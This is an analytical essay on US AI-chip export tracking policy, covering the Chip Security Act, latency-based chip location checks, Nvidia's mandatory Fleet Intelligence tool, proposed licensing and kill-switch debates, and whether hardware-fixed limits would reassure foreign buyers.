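Most of the political argument in late 2026 concerns tracking. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use a mechanism that shows whether chips have gone to a prohibited destination. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the act as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lists on-site audits, statements from approved companies and signal-based location checks among the acceptable mechanisms.

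A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is less than 600 km away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km away. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can make it seem closer only by moving its signing key or the chip itself.

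A location check does not protect the owner from either signer. It shows where a chip is, but the vendor key can still approve the same firmware as before. The check might even use the vendor key's broad powers. Transformer cites research suggesting the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars to roll out. If so, the chipmaker could add a new function to chips customers already own, which is the kind of change that worries buyers.

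The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds to the charge that location checks are spyware by saying that the software would be visible to the owner and under the owner's control. It says the software would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and could not stop the chip or read its work. This is a good answer, but it describes how the software should behave, and no hardware-fixed limit would stop a later version from doing more.

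The group also says that the act explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. The June text is weaker. Under it, nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders the chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. The text does not prohibit a chipmaker from building a kill switch or Congress from requiring one later.

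Several other parts of Huizenga's text would matter to a foreign buyer:

- It may not be construed to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, so it would give chipmakers no reason to build fixed limits.
- It would not apply to chips in the United States, and the requirements could differ by region and by customer.
- It would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.
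- It would require the department to study further mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and allow it to mandate some of them later.

The last provision is a legal way to widen what chips must do. A buyer could accept a chip that only reports its location and find a few years later that new exports, including replacements for that chip, must do more.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives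 had told him they could track the chips, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed them.

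On-site audits would add nothing to the chip, but they depend on the customer's cooperation. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that one customer blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the March version of the Act for allowing periodic inspections, because a customer that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand. Rehman would require random visits or very short notice.

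### From an optional tool to a licence

On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

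TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Nvidia Fleet Intelligence as an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers. It collects measurements without changing anything and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

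Customers can read the program's code and see what it sends, which is much more than they can do with an Nvidia GPU's encrypted firmware. But the program runs on the server and cannot limit what that firmware does. The attestation also depends on Nvidia's keys, so Nvidia can use it to learn about the customer's chips more reliably than the customer can use it to learn about Nvidia.

The decision also shows how an owner's consent can lose its value. In August 2025, Nvidia defended software features as optional and under the user's control. Fifteen months later, it required some customers to use one of them. No chip or signing key changed. Those customers can still refuse to install the program, but they may then be unable to buy Nvidia's chips.

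Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that the Chip Security Act would reveal where chips are but could not disable any that smugglers had diverted. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster was planning a bill with two parts, one to track chips and one to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act contains only the tracking part. Supporters can fairly say that it does not require a kill switch, but buyers can also point out that one of its sponsors has wanted a licensing requirement from the beginning.

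A licensing law would make the design of the policy key a matter of ordinary politics. Congress could specify a circuit that accepts only licences, which would give the buyer a hardware-fixed limit. It could instead leave the check in the chipmaker's firmware, which would be quicker and could cover chips already in use but would not give the buyer that limit.

### Would limits change buyers' minds?

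Supporters can argue that buyers of AI chips already live with the risks that the limits address. A foreign data centre runs firmware that the chipmaker can replace and the owner cannot read, so the owner relies mainly on the chipmaker's word. When the Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about backdoors in 2025, the company could deny that its chips had any but had no simple way to prove it. An open design and photographs of a random sample of chips could give buyers evidence that their own engineers can check.

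IFP compares hardware verification to the odometer in a used car. Before odometers, buyers worried that a car might be in worse condition than the seller claimed, and honest sellers could not prove otherwise. The comparison works well for claims about how a developer trained a model, but less well for a policy key, because the key can give someone the power to stop the chip and an odometer gives nobody that power over a car.

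The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that governments without a way to track chips will block exports to whole regions where smuggling is a risk, and that verification would let them approve more sales to trusted partners. A buyer in such a region might prefer a chip with a narrow, inspectable policy key to an export ban. This is probably the most persuasive reason for buyers to accept limits, though it depends on the exporting government allowing the sales in return.

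One objection is that these limits will do the least for the buyers who most need reassurance. A state that fears US pressure is mainly afraid that Washington will switch off its chips, which the policy key is designed to allow. The Korea Times reports that Beijing has repeatedly denounced the three chip bills before Congress as attempts to weaponise trade and technology. Showing buyers a circuit diagram cannot resolve this complaint, because it is about how the United States uses its power over supply.

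Built-in controls might also push customers towards other suppliers. Transformer describes the argument that surveillance features could drive foreign governments away from US technology and make Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, a more viable option. In 2025 Huawei was far behind in quality and scale, so many buyers had little choice. As alternatives improve, buyers who would have tolerated a policy key may be able to avoid it by buying elsewhere.

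The evidence is also hard for most buyers to use. Aarne and Petrie note that chip buyers are typically poorly equipped to assess security. A large state could pay for design reviews and photograph hundreds of chips, but a university or a small cloud company would have to rely on somebody else's report. With the limits in place, those buyers would be trusting an inspector instead of the chipmaker. That could still be an improvement if they can choose an inspector who answers to neither signer.

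The two sides disagree partly because they have different buyers in mind. The limits seem most likely to reassure a company that is based in a friendly country and accepts some oversight, but does not want a foreign regulator or chipmaker to read its models. They seem least likely to reassure a rival state that expects to be the target of a shutdown. Sharing the policy key among several governments or guaranteeing a minimum level of use would reassure that state more than any further restriction on reading data.

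No survey or trial appears to have measured whether hardware-fixed limits would change what buyers purchase. Past sales cannot show this either, because no buyer has yet been able to choose between two otherwise similar AI chips, one with limits on its signing keys and one without.
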